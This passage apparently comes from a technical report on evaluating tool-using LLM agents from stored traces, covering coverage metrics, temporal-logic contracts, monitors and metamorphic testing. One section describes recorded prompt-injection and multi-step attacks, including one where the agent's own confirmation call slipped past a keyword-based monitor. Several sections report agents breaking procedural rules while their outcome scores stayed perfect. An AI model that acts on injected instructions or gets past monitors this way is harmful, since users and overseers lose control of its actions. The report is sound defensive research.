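A team can also measure coverage against the agent's written instructions. *Skill Coverage* (Tan, Huang and Sun, 2026) does this for agent skills, which are reusable instructions for a type of task, such as editing spreadsheets. It turns each instruction into a rule with a condition and a required behaviour. For example, when the agent adds calculated values to a spreadsheet, it must use Excel formulas. A trace covers the rule if the condition came up, whether or not the agent obeyed. If the agent calculated the values in Python and pasted them in, the trace still covers the rule, even though the agent broke it.

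An LLM proposed rules from 202 skills, and human reviewers corrected them, leaving 4,283 rules. Five combinations of agent software and model then attempted 87 tasks three times each, and another LLM read the traces and labelled each rule as not covered, obeyed or broken. Average coverage ranged from 38.66% to 45.51%, so on average more than half of the rules never came up, even though the benchmark was built to show whether skills help.

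This could reveal gaps that Bhardwaj's measures miss. Suppose the support agent has instructions to escalate any refund above $100. If it has only escalated angry customers, the traces include the escalation tool, but none of them tests the refund instruction.

The extra detail uses more tokens, because a model produces every label. Some skills belong to several tasks, so each round of 87 tasks required 5,298 labels, and the whole study required almost 80,000. The labels also contain errors. In a sample of 359, the judge agreed with the human reviewers in 88.58% of cases on whether a trace covered a rule, while two humans agreed with each other in 98.05%. The sample came from only one of the five combinations. The gap between the highest and lowest coverage was about seven percentage points, and differences in how well the judge read each agent's traces could explain part of it. The number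 of rules is fixed, but the judge can wrongly report that a condition came up, so the result is no longer a guaranteed lower bound.

None of these measures shows which parts of the agent's own code ran. *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2026) studied this in ten popular open-source agents by running their developers' tests, which often replace the model with prepared responses. The study focused on code that depends on the model's output, such as the code that reads a tool call or reacts to a tool's result. On average, the tests ran 44.27% of the lines and 41.18% of the branches in this code. The share of lines run ranged from about 5% in RD-Agent to 93% in Kimi Code.

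Xiong and colleagues also examined a random sample of 700 decisions in this code. The tests never reached 49.86% of them, and reached another 24.57% without trying every outcome. Full coverage was highest for decisions about handling tool calls, at 38%, and lowest for those that coordinate the agent's work, at 14%. This is probably because a tool call has a fixed format that a developer can easily imitate, whereas coordination depends on what happened earlier in the run.

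Stored traces contain such histories, so they might help developers reach some of these decisions. But a trace records model outputs and tool calls, not which lines of code ran. To measure branch coverage, a team would have to rerun the code on the recorded outputs with a coverage tool.

### Does higher coverage mean that tests find more faults?

Bhardwaj's Proposition 4.2 states that if one test suite scores at least as high as another on all five coverage measures, it will find at least as many distinct faults on average, under "mild regularity conditions" that he does not spell out. He writes that his experiments validate this, but the section he points to reports the tokens, costs and response times of 5,250 runs, without coverage scores or numbers of faults. Experiments with deliberately introduced regressions were still in preparation, so no data support the proposition yet.

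High coverage may not mean that the traces test an agent well. Bhardwaj notes that calling a tool once with a trivial input counts as much towards tool coverage as calling it with many different ones. The coverage measures also don't account for what the checkers check. A team could collect a thousand varied traces and have excellent coverage, but miss every wrong refund because it never checks the refund amount.

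He also appeals to what he calls a well-established correlation between coverage and fault detection in ordinary software, but the evidence is mixed. Large test suites tend to have high coverage and find many faults, so a fair comparison has to account for size. *Silent Success* (2026) summarises a study by Inozemtseva and Holmes, who measured 31,000 test suites for five Java systems and found only a low to moderate correlation once they controlled for size. They advised against using coverage as a quality target. *On the Effectiveness of Snapshot Testing* (2026) describes work by Kochhar and colleagues, who found a moderate correlation in one real system and a strong correlation in another.

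Newer results suggest that the correlation between coverage and bug detection depends on what is being compared. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?* (2026) evaluates test suites written by language models on real bugs. Across all the suites, every correlation was below 0.5, and among suites written by the same model, it was typically below 0.2. The correlation was much stronger when each model counted as a single data point, probably because a model that writes better tests achieves both higher coverage and better detection.

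The ten agents that Xiong and colleagues studied show a similar pattern. The researchers planted small faults in the code that depends on model output and counted how many the developers' tests caught. Across the agents, the correlation between branch coverage and the share of faults caught is about 0.95, calculated from their published figures. The correlation is partly unavoidable, because a test can't catch a fault in code it never runs, and well-run projects probably score higher on both measures. For a team deciding whether to extend its own tests, the weak correlations within a single model are more relevant than the strong ones between models or projects.

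A test has to check what the code does as well as run it. On average, the existing tests caught 33.60% of the planted faults, and another 25.92% went unnoticed even though a test ran the faulty code. Checks seem to matter at least as much as coverage. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) cites a study by Zhang and Mesbah in which the number of assertions (explicit checks in the test code) correlated strongly with the ability to find faults.

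Coverage of instructions may be a better guide to fault detection than coverage of code. *Prompt Coverage Adequacy* (2026) tests programs written by a language model and measures how much of the original prompt the tests cover. Suites with higher prompt coverage tended to detect more faults, even when compared with suites of the same size. When an LLM wrote extra tests to fill gaps in code coverage, the suites detected 18.2% of the faults in one benchmark and 23.5% in another. Filling gaps in prompt coverage raised detection by more than 30 percentage points in both. These results are encouraging for measures like Skill Coverage, though the tests were of ordinary programs, not agents.

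Tan and colleagues did not test whether higher skill coverage finds more faults. They did compare coverage with task success, and across the five combinations, those with higher coverage did not consistently have higher success rates. Claude Code with Opus 4.7 succeeded on 52.87% of tasks and had the lowest coverage, while OpenHands with DeepSeek V4 Pro succeeded on 40.23% and had the highest. Within every combination, successful runs covered 5 to 17 percentage points more of the rules than failed runs did. This may only be because an agent that gives up early encounters fewer of the conditions.

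### Using gaps to choose the next live runs

Even if the overall score is not useful, the gaps suggest what to test next. Bhardwaj's algorithm finds the measure with the largest percentage shortfall from its target and calls for a new input designed to raise it, but does not specify how to write that input. For the support agent, the obvious gap is `escalate`, so a developer might write a complaint about a $250 coat and run the agent on it a few times, for a few cents a run.

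Before doing so, she should read some of the traces, because the 75% tool coverage could have either of two explanations. Perhaps no customer needed a human, so the gap is in the inputs. Or perhaps one did and the agent paid the refund anyway, in which case the team already has a recording of the fault.

HarnessTester, a tool built by Xiong and colleagues, provides the best evidence that filling coverage gaps finds faults. It looks for untested code that depends on model output and has an LLM write tests for it, with guidance on the data and earlier steps the code expects. In two hours per project, it raised branch coverage of this code by an average of 25 percentage points. In recent versions of the agents, it found 88 previously unknown bugs for about $82 in model costs, and developers have confirmed 69 of them.

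HarnessTester did less well on old bugs. Xiong and colleagues collected 250 bugs that developers had already fixed, and told each tool which function or class contained the bug. HarnessTester exposed 43 of them, a version without the special guidance exposed 15, and the best existing tools exposed 2.

All coverage figures describe the version of the agent that produced the traces. If the shop rewrites the agent's prompt, tool coverage calculated from the old traces is still 75%, even though they contain no tool calls by the new version. Adding a fifth tool would lower the figure to 60%. Tool coverage changes with the list of tools but not with the prompt or model, although a new prompt or model could change the agent's behaviour much more. The recorded inputs are still useful for live runs of the new version. For example, the complaint that made the agent look up an order twice is a good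 choice, and the new version may handle it completely differently.

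## Can stored traces show that an agent keeps or breaks its rules?

A shop might require its support agent to look up every order before refunding it and never to refund more than the customer paid. Rules like these, which every run must obey, are called contracts. Stored traces are well suited to checking them because the checker doesn't need to know the correct reply to each customer. Bhardwaj lists contract checking as sound, with a live cost of $0. That is fair for violations that code can detect in a complete trace, but misleading when the checker finds nothing wrong or when only a model can check the rule.

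### What a rule has to read

Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, distinguish rules about a single call, about data from earlier in the run, about elapsed time and about the meaning of text. Rules about the order of calls are common enough to list separately:

| What the rule is about | Example for the support agent | What the checker reads |
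|---|---|---|
| One call | No refund exceeds $100 | The call's arguments |
| Order of calls | No refund before a lookup | Tool names, in order |
| Data carried between calls | The refund is for the order that the agent looked up, and no larger than its price | Arguments and results |
| Timing | The policy check is less than an hour old when the agent pays | Timestamps |
| Meaning of text | The agent never promises a refund that the policy rules out | The reply and the policy |

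Code can check everything in this table except the meaning of text, which usually needs an LLM judge.

Some rules also depend on facts that no tool returned. In *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested agents on a shop's rule that refunds must go to the original payment method or an existing gift card. A simulated customer who had paid by credit card asked for the refund to go to PayPal, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to send it there, although its instructions contained the rule. The refund call includes the new payment method, but the trace may not include the original one, so their checker queries the shop's data while the agent runs. An offline checker can't rely on querying the data later, because it may have changed. Unless someone stored the original payment method with the trace, the offline checker should return "inconclusive".

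### Checking rules about order

Temporal logic is a notation for statements about what must happen before or after what. Amir Pnueli proposed it for computer programs in 1977. The usual version, linear temporal logic, describes runs that never end. An agent's run does end, so Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a survey of 38 studies, define safety rules with a version for finite traces. Three of its operators are enough for two simple rules:

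- $\mathsf{G}\,a$ means that $a$ holds at every step from here to the end.
- $\mathsf{F}\,a$ means that $a$ holds at this step or a later one.
- $a\,\mathsf{W}\,b$ means that $a$ holds at every step before the first $b$, or to the end if $b$ never happens.

"No refund before a lookup" and "every escalation is eventually answered" become

$$\neg\text{refund}\;\mathsf{W}\;\text{lookup} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathsf{G}(\text{escalate}\rightarrow\mathsf{F}\,\text{reply}).$$

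Suppose the customer with the broken headphones also complains about a $250 coat from the same order. The agent refunds the headphones and passes the coat to an employee, because it costs more than the $100 limit:

| Step | Event | No refund before a lookup | Every escalation is eventually answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `lookup_order` | Kept, whatever follows | Nothing to answer |
| 2 | `check_policy` | Kept | Nothing to answer |
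| 3 | `issue_refund` | Kept | Nothing to answer |
| 4 | `escalate` | Kept | Waiting for a reply |
| 5 | The employee replies | Kept | Answered so far |

If the recording had stopped after step 4, the checker couldn't determine whether the agent's escalation went unanswered, because a reply might have come later. The same is true of any cut-off trace, so none can show that the agent broke the escalation rule. But if the agent had started by calling `issue_refund`, a recording of that single step would be enough to show that it broke the refund rule, because a later lookup couldn't undo the early refund.

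*AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) describes a system for writing such rules and checking traces against them. It uses the standard term "bad prefix" for the beginning of a trace that breaks a rule however the run continues, and the system can block a call that would complete one. It checks "eventually" rules only after the run ends, when a missing reply counts as a violation.

It isn't always clear when a run is over. If a team stores each user message and the agent's response as a separate trace, an employee's reply to an escalation the next morning will be in a different trace, and the checker will wrongly report that the escalation went unanswered. If the rule has a deadline, such as "Every escalation is answered within 24 hours", the checker can detect a violation once 24 hours have passed, provided the recorder stores times and the team joins the traces of one conversation.

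Small differences in how a developer writes a rule can change the verdict. The refund formula above accepts any number of refunds after a single lookup, even for other orders. A stricter version applies to each order $o$ separately,

$$\forall o\;\mathsf{G}\big(\text{refund}(o)\rightarrow\mathsf{O}\,\text{lookup}(o)\big),$$

where $\mathsf{O}$ means "at some point up to now". AgentLTL has a ready-made predicate, `Before`, which compares the first call of one tool with the first call of another and is false if either never happens. A developer who used `Before(lookup_order, issue_refund)` as the whole rule would fail every run in which the agent correctly refused a refund. She would also miss a second refund for an order that the agent never looked up.

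### What a violation proves and what clean traces prove

The second part of Bhardwaj's Theorem 7.3 is about contracts. If any trace $\tau$ in the store has an output that breaks the contract $\phi$, then the agent has some chance of breaking it on a random input:

$$\exists\,\tau:\ \text{out}(\tau)\not\models\phi \;\Longrightarrow\; \mathbb{P}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\text{out}(A(x))\not\models\phi\big]>0.$$

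A stored trace in which the agent breaks a rule shows that the agent has some chance of breaking it, because the agent produced that trace on a real input. This holds if the trace is accurate and the checker reads it correctly. The conclusion applies only to the version that produced the trace, and the chance could be one run in five or one in a million.

As written, the theorem doesn't cover rules about the order of steps. Bhardwaj defines $\text{out}(\tau)$ as the output of the last step, and an agent can end with "I have refunded $59.00 for order 4417" whether or not it looked up the order first. Replacing $\text{out}(\tau)$ with the whole trace fixes this, and the same proof works. His experiments don't test the theorem on contracts either. One of his seven sets of runs, with 750 trials, was for contract evaluation, but he doesn't report the number of violations.

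The theorem doesn't say what follows when the checker finds no violation. If the agent breaks a rule in a share $p$ of its runs, the chance that $n$ independent traces are all clean is $(1-p)^n$. The largest $p$ that would still produce a clean store at least 5% of the time satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If an agent keeps a rule in all 300 recorded traces, a team can say with 95% confidence that it breaks the rule in at most 1% of runs. Statisticians call this calculation the rule of three. At 1%, an agent that handles 10,000 conversations a day could still break the rule in 100 of them. Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes 3,000 traces without a violation.

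Several things can make the real bound weaker:

- The rule may rarely apply. If only 20 of the 300 traces contain a refund, the other 280 can't break the refund rule. The agent could still be breaking it in about 14% of the runs in which it pays a refund.
- The traces may come in groups. The 1,000 traces from 50 business customers discussed earlier were worth only about 95 independent ones, which would raise the bound from 0.3% to about 3%.
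- The checker may miss violations. If it notices only half of them, 300 clean verdicts give a bound of 2% instead of 1%.

The bound holds only if the traces are representative, whereas a recorded violation shows that the agent broke a rule even if they are not. After a change to the prompt or model, earlier clean traces no longer count toward the bound.

Offline checking needs only a small set of stored traces to find rules that agents break often. In simulated retail and airline conversations without any enforcement, Kamath and colleagues measured conformance to the tool rules at 77.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 83.7% for GPT-5. At either rate, 20 independent traces would contain at least one violation more than 95% of the time. Establishing that a serious fault is rare, however, takes thousands of relevant traces.

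### Correct answers from runs that broke the rules

Contracts can also reveal faults that a check of the final answer would miss. Elkoussy and Perez illustrate this with two runs of an agent that answers questions about code. In one, the agent searches the repository and reads a file before answering. In the other, it gives the same answer from memory without calling a tool. A checker that reads only the answer would pass both runs, but an answer from memory will be wrong once the code has changed.

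AgentLTL gives each rule a weight and calculates a compliance score for the whole trace:

$$C = 1-\frac{\text{total weight of the broken rules}}{\text{total weight of all rules}}.$$

Code computes the score from the stored calls, arguments and results, without a model. The weights range from 1 for exact arguments to 4 for the order of the whole sequence. In the worked example the weights add up to 46.5, so a run that broke only the rule about the whole sequence would still score 0.91. That makes the score useful for comparing models or training them, as Elkoussy and Perez do. It is less useful for deciding whether to release an agent, because a shop wouldn't accept an agent that issued refunds without a lookup, even if it obeyed its other rules.

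In the main experiment, seven models followed twelve kinds of procedure, such as loops and branches, using simple arithmetic tools. A program generated the correct trace for each task and derived the rules from it. Each model made 360 runs without interference, and the checker scored them afterwards. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the right answer in 94.4% of its runs but passed only 15.3% of the checks on the whole sequence, and its average compliance score was 0.735. Qwen3-Next-80B had a higher compliance score, 0.874, but gave the right answer in only 43.3% of its runs. Every model did worst on the checks of whole-sequence order.

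Elkoussy and Perez suspect that many of these violations come from models that skip steps or send several calls at once instead of in order. Sending calls together may do no harm with arithmetic tools, but a support agent that sent `check_policy` and `issue_refund` together would issue the refund before the check showed whether the policy allowed it.

They also tested a data rule they call grounding, which requires every identifier, file path and number in the final answer to appear in the output of some tool. Three models answered 160 questions about where 16 Python projects define a particular function or class, which gave 1,917 usable traces. With an ordinary prompt, the two larger models answered about half the questions correctly, but none of those correct answers passed the grounding check. With a stricter prompt to answer only from retrieved evidence or refuse, more answers passed,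 but most of the additional passes were refusals, which pass automatically because they contain nothing to check.

The models may have answered from memory, but the rule may also be too strict. An LLM judge that read the same traces rated 6.4% of the answers as supported, while the rule passed 20.9%. The two agreed on 77.6% of traces, only slightly more than the 75% or so expected if verdicts were given at random in those proportions. Elkoussy and Perez conclude that passing the rule is necessary but not sufficient for the judge's approval. But it can't be necessary, because their figures imply that only about 2.5% of traces passed both checks, so the rule rejected more than half of the answers the judge accepted.

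The refund trace shows how such a rule can misjudge replies. The reply "I have refunded $59.00 for order 4417" fails because the order number came from the customer's message, not from a tool. "I have refunded $100" passes because `check_policy` returned that number, even though the agent refunded only $59. A better rule for this agent would compare the amount in the reply with the amount in the refund call.

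### Recorded attacks replayed through a monitor

Kekatos and colleagues tested contracts on traces that other researchers had published, so they didn't run an agent or call a model. AgentDojo contains runs in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads, such as an email, and runs without an attack. STAC contains 483 attacks, each a sequence of calls that look harmless individually but end in a harmful step. R-Judge contains 571 records that people have labelled safe or unsafe.

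The researchers wrote five general rules, covering deletions, switching off protections, payments, sending data out, and changing settings or controlling devices. Each rule requires an approval earlier in the run. A script translated tool names into events by looking for keywords, and the researchers checked those events with MonPoly, an existing program that tests event logs against temporal rules. In one STAC attack, for example, the agent called `search_db`, `read`, `confirm_for_deletion` and `delete`. The script ignored the first two calls and recorded an approval followed by a deletion, so MonPoly raised no alarm. But the agent made the confirmation call itself, and the call's name alone doesn't establish that a person agreed.

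| Recorded runs | Flagged | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, successful attacks | 1,354 of 1,931 | 70.1% |
| AgentDojo, benign runs | 36 of 123 | 29.3% |
| STAC, attacks | 347 of 483 | 71.8% |
| R-Judge, unsafe records | 71 of 301 | 23.6% |
| R-Judge, safe records | 44 of 270 | 16.3% |

The AgentDojo figures are for GPT-4o, an older model. The benign sample is small, so the 95% confidence interval for its flag rate is wide, from 22% to 38%. Even so, the rules flagged far too many harmless runs for a company to block everything they flag. If 100 of 10,000 runs were successful attacks, the rules would flag about 70 of them and about 2,900 harmless runs, so only one alarm in 42 would be an attack. Kekatos and colleagues consider the general rules suitable for choosing runs for people to review, but not for blocking actions automatically. The rules flag few of the unsafe R-Judge records because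 most of those records are unsafe for what the text says, such as bad advice or a privacy leak, and the rules don't analyze the meaning of text.

The researchers attribute the high rate of false alarms to the records, because none of the AgentDojo runs contains an approval. The condition "unless someone approved it" therefore never applied, and the rules flagged every action of a risky type. A list of forbidden keywords would have produced the same results. False alarms were most common in banking, where the task is often to pay someone. The rules caught 97.4% of successful attacks there but also flagged 79.2% of benign runs.

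Each AgentDojo run has only one user message, at the start, so the user never gets a chance to approve what the agent proposes, and a better recorder wouldn't have helped. STAC has several user messages per run, but the researchers found an approval before the harmful step in only 3 of its 483 attacks. In τ-bench, a collection of simulated customer-service conversations whose policy requires confirmation, 52.5% of 1,980 traces contain an approval before the agent changes anything. Temporal rules would probably work better on such traces, but τ-bench has no attacks to detect.

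These false alarms also show that a "sound" violation verdict establishes only that a run broke the rule as written. In a benign run with an unapproved payment, the user had asked for the payment in the first message, but the rule didn't count that as approval. The verdict is correct under the contract, even though the rule forbids the wrong thing.

Translating tool names into events caused other errors. The keyword `ack`, meant for acknowledgements, also matched the end of "Slack", so 595 calls to tools such as `invite_user_to_slack` counted as approvals and suppressed later alarms. The keyword `transaction` matched `get_most_recent_transactions`, so reading a list of payments counted as making one. Correcting such errors raised detection on AgentDojo from 61.6% to 70.1% and lowered the share of flagged benign runs from 31.7% to 29.3%.

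Some translation errors remained, as the keywords gave exactly the right class for 47 of the 54 tool names that the researchers had classified by hand. Using the hand-made classes raised detection to 79.9%, but also raised the share of flagged benign runs to 43.9%. The logic was more reliable. MonPoly, its formally verified version, an independent monitor and the researchers' own implementation each flagged 347 attacks in STAC. A team that checks contracts this way should therefore spend more effort testing the translation than the monitor.

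Rules that use data from earlier in the run raised fewer false alarms. In banking, replacing "flag every payment" with "flag payments to anyone who doesn't appear in the earlier account data" cut false alarms from 11 of 25 benign runs (44%) to 6 (24%). Detection of successful attacks fell less, from 79.2% to 70.0%. Across 700 benign banking runs from many models, the new rule removed 75 alarms and added none. A similar rule about email recipients lowered the false alarm rate from 15.2% to 10.9%.

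Kekatos and colleagues couldn't test timing rules on these collections because none of them records when a call happened. They wrote their own logs, including one with a rule that consent to export data expires after 24 hours. MonPoly accepted an export 12 hours after consent and flagged the same export after 48 hours. This shows that the notation can express such rules, but it doesn't measure how often real agents break them.

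### Twelve fields for a checkable trace

From these gaps, the researchers derived twelve fields that every recorded event should have. For the refund in step 3 of the original trace, they might contain the following invented values:

| Question | Fields | Example |
|---|---|---|
| When, and in which conversation? | `timestamp`, `session_id` | 26 November, 10:04:09; conversation 881 |
| Who did what? | `actor`, `tool`, `action` | The agent; `issue_refund`; payment |
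| To what, and to whom? | `object`, `recipient` | Order 4417; the card used for the order |
| Who allowed it? | `approval_id` | The policy check in step 2 |
| Where did the information come from? | `source`, `trust_domain` | `lookup_order`; the shop's own database |
| What changed? | `state_before`, `state_after` | Not refunded; refunded |

The three attack collections record the tool and the action, and sometimes the object or recipient, but not timestamps, approval numbers, conversation numbers, states or trust labels. Kekatos and colleagues argue that these fields are easy to record because the software around the agent already has them when it makes the call. But an approval number is useful only if the agent sometimes stops to ask for approval.

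The list is a minimum, and a support team would need to add to it. It has no field for a call's other arguments, so a checker couldn't enforce the $100 limit unless the recorded state happened to include the amount. It also omits the agent version, so nobody could tell which version broke the rule.

The trust label matters because traces contain text from outsiders, such as customers' messages and incoming emails. A checker can't treat anything an attacker could have written as evidence that an action was allowed.

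### Rules taken from the agent's own prompt

Writing contracts by hand takes time, and many of an agent's rules are already in its prompt. Agent-Pex, a tool from Microsoft, uses a model to extract those rules from the prompt. Microsoft reports on the project's web page that Agent-Pex has checked more than 5,000 traces from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, covering four models and three kinds of customer service. *Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) describes a smaller study of 424 traces from three models.

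For the airline agent, the extraction produced 68 rules about what the agent may say and 36 about the order of its actions. An LLM judge compared each trace with these rules. The benchmark itself scores only the outcome. In 48 (83%) of 58 traces with perfect benchmark scores, Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke at least one procedural rule.

Most of these violations were probably minor. The airline prompt forbids writing to the user and calling a tool in the same message, and Claude did so in 128 of its 140 traces. This accounted for 449 of the 723 violations the judge counted. Others could have been serious. In seven cases, o4-mini changed an account without first verifying the customer's identity.

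Agent-Pex also has a model predict the steps the agent should take, and reports departures from that plan. In one airline run, the agent cancelled two duplicate bookings correctly but lost points for not reloading the reservations to confirm. That step came from the predicted plan, so skipping it doesn't necessarily break the agent's rules.

Checking one trace with Agent-Pex takes about nine model calls and 77,621 tokens, which cost $0.019 with the small model that Sharma and colleagues used. At that price, checking 5,000 traces would cost about $95. The invented refund run cost $0.022, so for an agent that cheap, checking an old trace would save almost nothing compared with a new run, but it would save a great deal for agents whose runs cost dollars.

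Code can do many of the checks without running a model on every trace. It can test whether a message contains both text and a tool call, whether an identity check came before an account change, and whether the arguments have the right type. Other checks need a model, such as whether a comment was subjective or whether the agent offered information it didn't have. Sharma and colleagues suggest that future tools separate the two kinds of rule, so that code handles whatever it can.

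The evidence that the verdicts are right is encouraging but limited. People reviewed 13 violations that the judge had reported for telecom traces and found no false alarms. By the same calculation as for clean traces, up to about a fifth of such reports could still be wrong. The researchers scored each trace only once, so they don't know how much the scores would change if the judge scored the same trace again.

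Errors in extraction could matter more, because one wrong rule affects every trace. Of ten extracted rules that people compared with the prompt, nine were correct and one had lost a condition. If the prompt requires the agent to escalate refunds above $100 but the extracted rule omits the threshold, the checker will flag every small refund the agent correctly pays. Translating rules into a formal language can introduce further errors. Dantas and colleagues cite a benchmark on which only 24.8% to 34.2% of models' translations into a language for planning problems had the right meaning. Planning problems differ from the rules discussed here, and newer models may do better, but someone who knows the shop's policy should still read each rule before a checker applies it to thousands of traces.

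## Can metamorphic relations be checked without running the agent again?

Contracts only work where a team can write down a rule for each run. Suppose a customer complains that a jacket "looks different from the photo". Staff might disagree about whether to give her a refund, a discount or an apology, but they would probably agree that the decision shouldn't depend on whether she spelled "jacket" correctly. Metamorphic testing relies on expectations like this about how the outputs for two related inputs should compare, so the tester doesn't need to know the right output for either.

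### Why the usual procedure includes another run

*Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) introduced the method for programs whose outputs are hard to check. One of its examples is a program that finds the shortest path between two points in a network. In a large network, it is hard to confirm that no shorter path exists. But if every connection works in both directions, the shortest path from $a$ to $b$ must be as long as the one from $b$ to $a$. A tester can run the program both ways and compare the lengths. If they differ, the program has a bug, even if the tester can't tell which answer is wrong.

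Chen and his co-authors also wanted to learn more from tests that had passed. In another example, a faulty search program correctly finds 25 in the list 4, 6, 10, 15, 18, 25, 40. Searching for 25's neighbours, 18 and 40, exposes the fault because the program finds neither.

A rule that links the outputs for related inputs is called a metamorphic relation. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models*, a survey of 93 studies, divide the usual procedure into four steps. For the support agent, they might look like this:

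1. Choose a source input, such as the complaint about the broken headphones.
2. Transform it into a follow-up input, for example by adding two spelling mistakes.
3. Run the agent on both inputs.
4. Check whether the outputs satisfy the relation, here that the agent pays the same refund both times.

A trace store can supply the source input and its output, but the agent still has to run on the follow-up input. In *Metamorphic Testing for Web System Security*, Bayati Chaleshtari, Pastore and colleagues (2022) also distinguish metamorphic relations from invariants, which must hold in each individual run. Their tool looks for security holes in websites. In one test, it requests a page offered only to user A, once as user A and once as user B. If both receive the same page, the tool reports a problem, even though each response could look normal on its own.

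### The run that an ordinary log lacks

The third part of Theorem 7.3 is about violation rates. Bhardwaj states that the share of stored pairs that violate a relation, $\hat{q}_{\text{store}}$, is an unbiased estimate of the true rate:

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat{q}_{\text{store}}] = q_{\text{true}} = \mathbb{P}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\neg\mathcal{R}(A(x),A(\phi(x)))\big].$$

Here $x$ is an input from production traffic $\mathcal{D}$, $\phi(x)$ is its transformed version, and $\mathcal{R}$ is the relation between the two runs. The proof pairs stored traces "with their metamorphic transforms". But an ordinary log contains only $A(x)$, not $A(\phi(x))$. For example, it contains the agent's run on a customer's message, but no run on a copy with two extra spelling mistakes. The text of a stored message can be transformed without running the agent, but finding out what the agent does with the new text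 takes a live run.

The claim holds if the follow-up runs were already recorded, both runs in each pair come from the same agent version, and the source inputs are representative of live traffic. Selective logging does even more damage to pairs than to single traces, because a pair survives only if the log keeps both runs. Even if wording had no effect, about 41% of the surviving pairs in the earlier log, which kept every failure but only 5% of successes, would contain one success and one failure, compared with about 4% of all pairs.

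Bhardwaj's experiments don't settle the question. He used 750 trials for metamorphic analysis but doesn't report how many violations he found. His table lists metamorphic relations as "Sound (unbiased)", but individual verdicts can be wrong even when the overall rate is unbiased.

Some tools store complete pairs. *LLMORPH* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025) describes a program that queries a model with the source and follow-up inputs and saves both inputs and both outputs in one file. With this file, a team could change its definition of "the same answer" and recheck every pair without querying the tested model again.

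Without stored pairs, a team can still save the cost of the source runs by using logged ones. Testing one relation on 300 logged messages then takes 300 new runs instead of 600. Those 300 runs cost $6.60 for the invented support agent, at 2.2 cents a run, and $1,500 to $4,500 for an agent that costs $5 to $15 a run. The relative saving shrinks as the team adds relations, because the relations can share source runs. Ten relations on the same 300 messages take 3,000 new runs with the log and 3,300 without it, a saving of about 9%.

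The new runs also need a test copy of the shop's data, restored to its state before the original run. Chen and colleagues warned in 1998 that follow-up tests on a live system should not modify its database. If the support agent handled a misspelled copy of the headphones complaint in production, it might refund order 4417 again. Or it might find the earlier refund and correctly decline to pay, which would look like a violation of the metamorphic relation.

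### Which of the nine relations fit stored traces

Bhardwaj proposes nine relations for agents. They differ a great deal in what a tester needs:

| Relation | What should hold | Can ordinary traces test it? |
|---|---|---|
| Format compliance | The output has the required format | Yes, one trace at a time |
| Constraint preservation | The output obeys limits stated in the input, such as a maximum of 100 words | Yes, one trace at a time |
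| Pipeline consistency | When one agent passes on a correct intermediate result, the next agent usually finishes correctly | Yes, if traces include the intermediate result |
| Monotonic difficulty | On average, harder inputs do not get higher scores | Yes, if the inputs have difficulty labels |
| Document order | Shuffling the retrieved documents leaves the facts in the answer unchanged | Only if the agent ran with both orders |
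| Tool order | Shuffling the list of tools leaves the result unchanged | Only if the agent ran with both orders |
| Noise robustness | A small change to the input leaves the test verdict unchanged | Only if the store has enough runs of both inputs |
| Agent substitutability | Replacing an agent with an equivalent one leaves the pipeline's verdict unchanged | Only if both pipelines ran on the same inputs |
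| Idempotence | Running the agent on its own output changes nothing | Only if someone fed the output back in |

Format compliance and constraint preservation are contracts rather than metamorphic relations, because each concerns a single run and Bhardwaj himself defines a metamorphic relation as a property of pairs of runs.

Pipeline consistency also needs only one trace at a time, but the checker has to know whether the intermediate and final results are correct. This loses the main advantage of metamorphic testing, which is that it doesn't require knowing the correct answers. The relation also concerns a rate across traces. If the final result is correct in 92 of the 100 traces with a correct intermediate result, the pipeline meets a 90% requirement in this sample, but the margin is too small to be confident that future runs will meet it.

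Monotonic difficulty compares averages, so it doesn't require matched pairs. However, a team that measures difficulty by the number of steps the agent took will label easy requests as hard whenever the agent took many unnecessary steps. The easy and hard groups may also differ in ways other than difficulty. If business customers send most of the hard requests and also write clearer messages, the agent could score higher on hard requests even if nothing is wrong with it.

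The other five relations need runs that an ordinary log contains only by chance. Tool order and substitutability compare two agent versions, since changing the list of tools or replacing an agent creates a new version. A log might contain traces from both versions if a developer once reordered the tools and changed nothing else, but customers would have sent different messages to each version. Noise robustness is especially demanding because it compares test verdicts, each based on many runs. Idempotence suits agents that tidy up code, which a user may happen to run twice on the same file, but it makes little sense for refunds.

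### Pairs that customers create themselves

In a large log, some customers will have asked for the same thing in different words. These natural pairs look like free metamorphic tests. Suppose another customer also received broken headphones:

| | Order 4417 | Order 4892 |
|---|---|---|
| Message | The headphones arrived broken. Can I have my money back? | headphones dead out of the box, refund pls |
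| Order record | Headphones, $59, delivered six days ago | Headphones, $59, delivered six days ago |
| Reason given to `check_policy` | damaged | unwanted |
| Policy result | Refund allowed, up to $100 | No refund once opened |
| Agent's action | Refunds $59 | Refuses |

The two messages make the same request, but the agent treated them differently. Before calling this a violation, the team has to rule out several innocent explanations:

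- The account may be in a different state. If the shop had already refunded order 4892, the agent would be right to refuse.
- The shop may have changed its refund policy between the two conversations.
- The customers may differ. One could have a business contract with different terms, or could have said earlier in the conversation that the headphones worked but were uncomfortable.

A program can discard pairs that differ in these respects if the traces contain the relevant facts. It should match only on facts that predate the run, such as the price and delivery date. Matching on the policy result too would discard this pair. The results differ because the agent gave `check_policy` the wrong reason, which is the sort of mistake the test should find.

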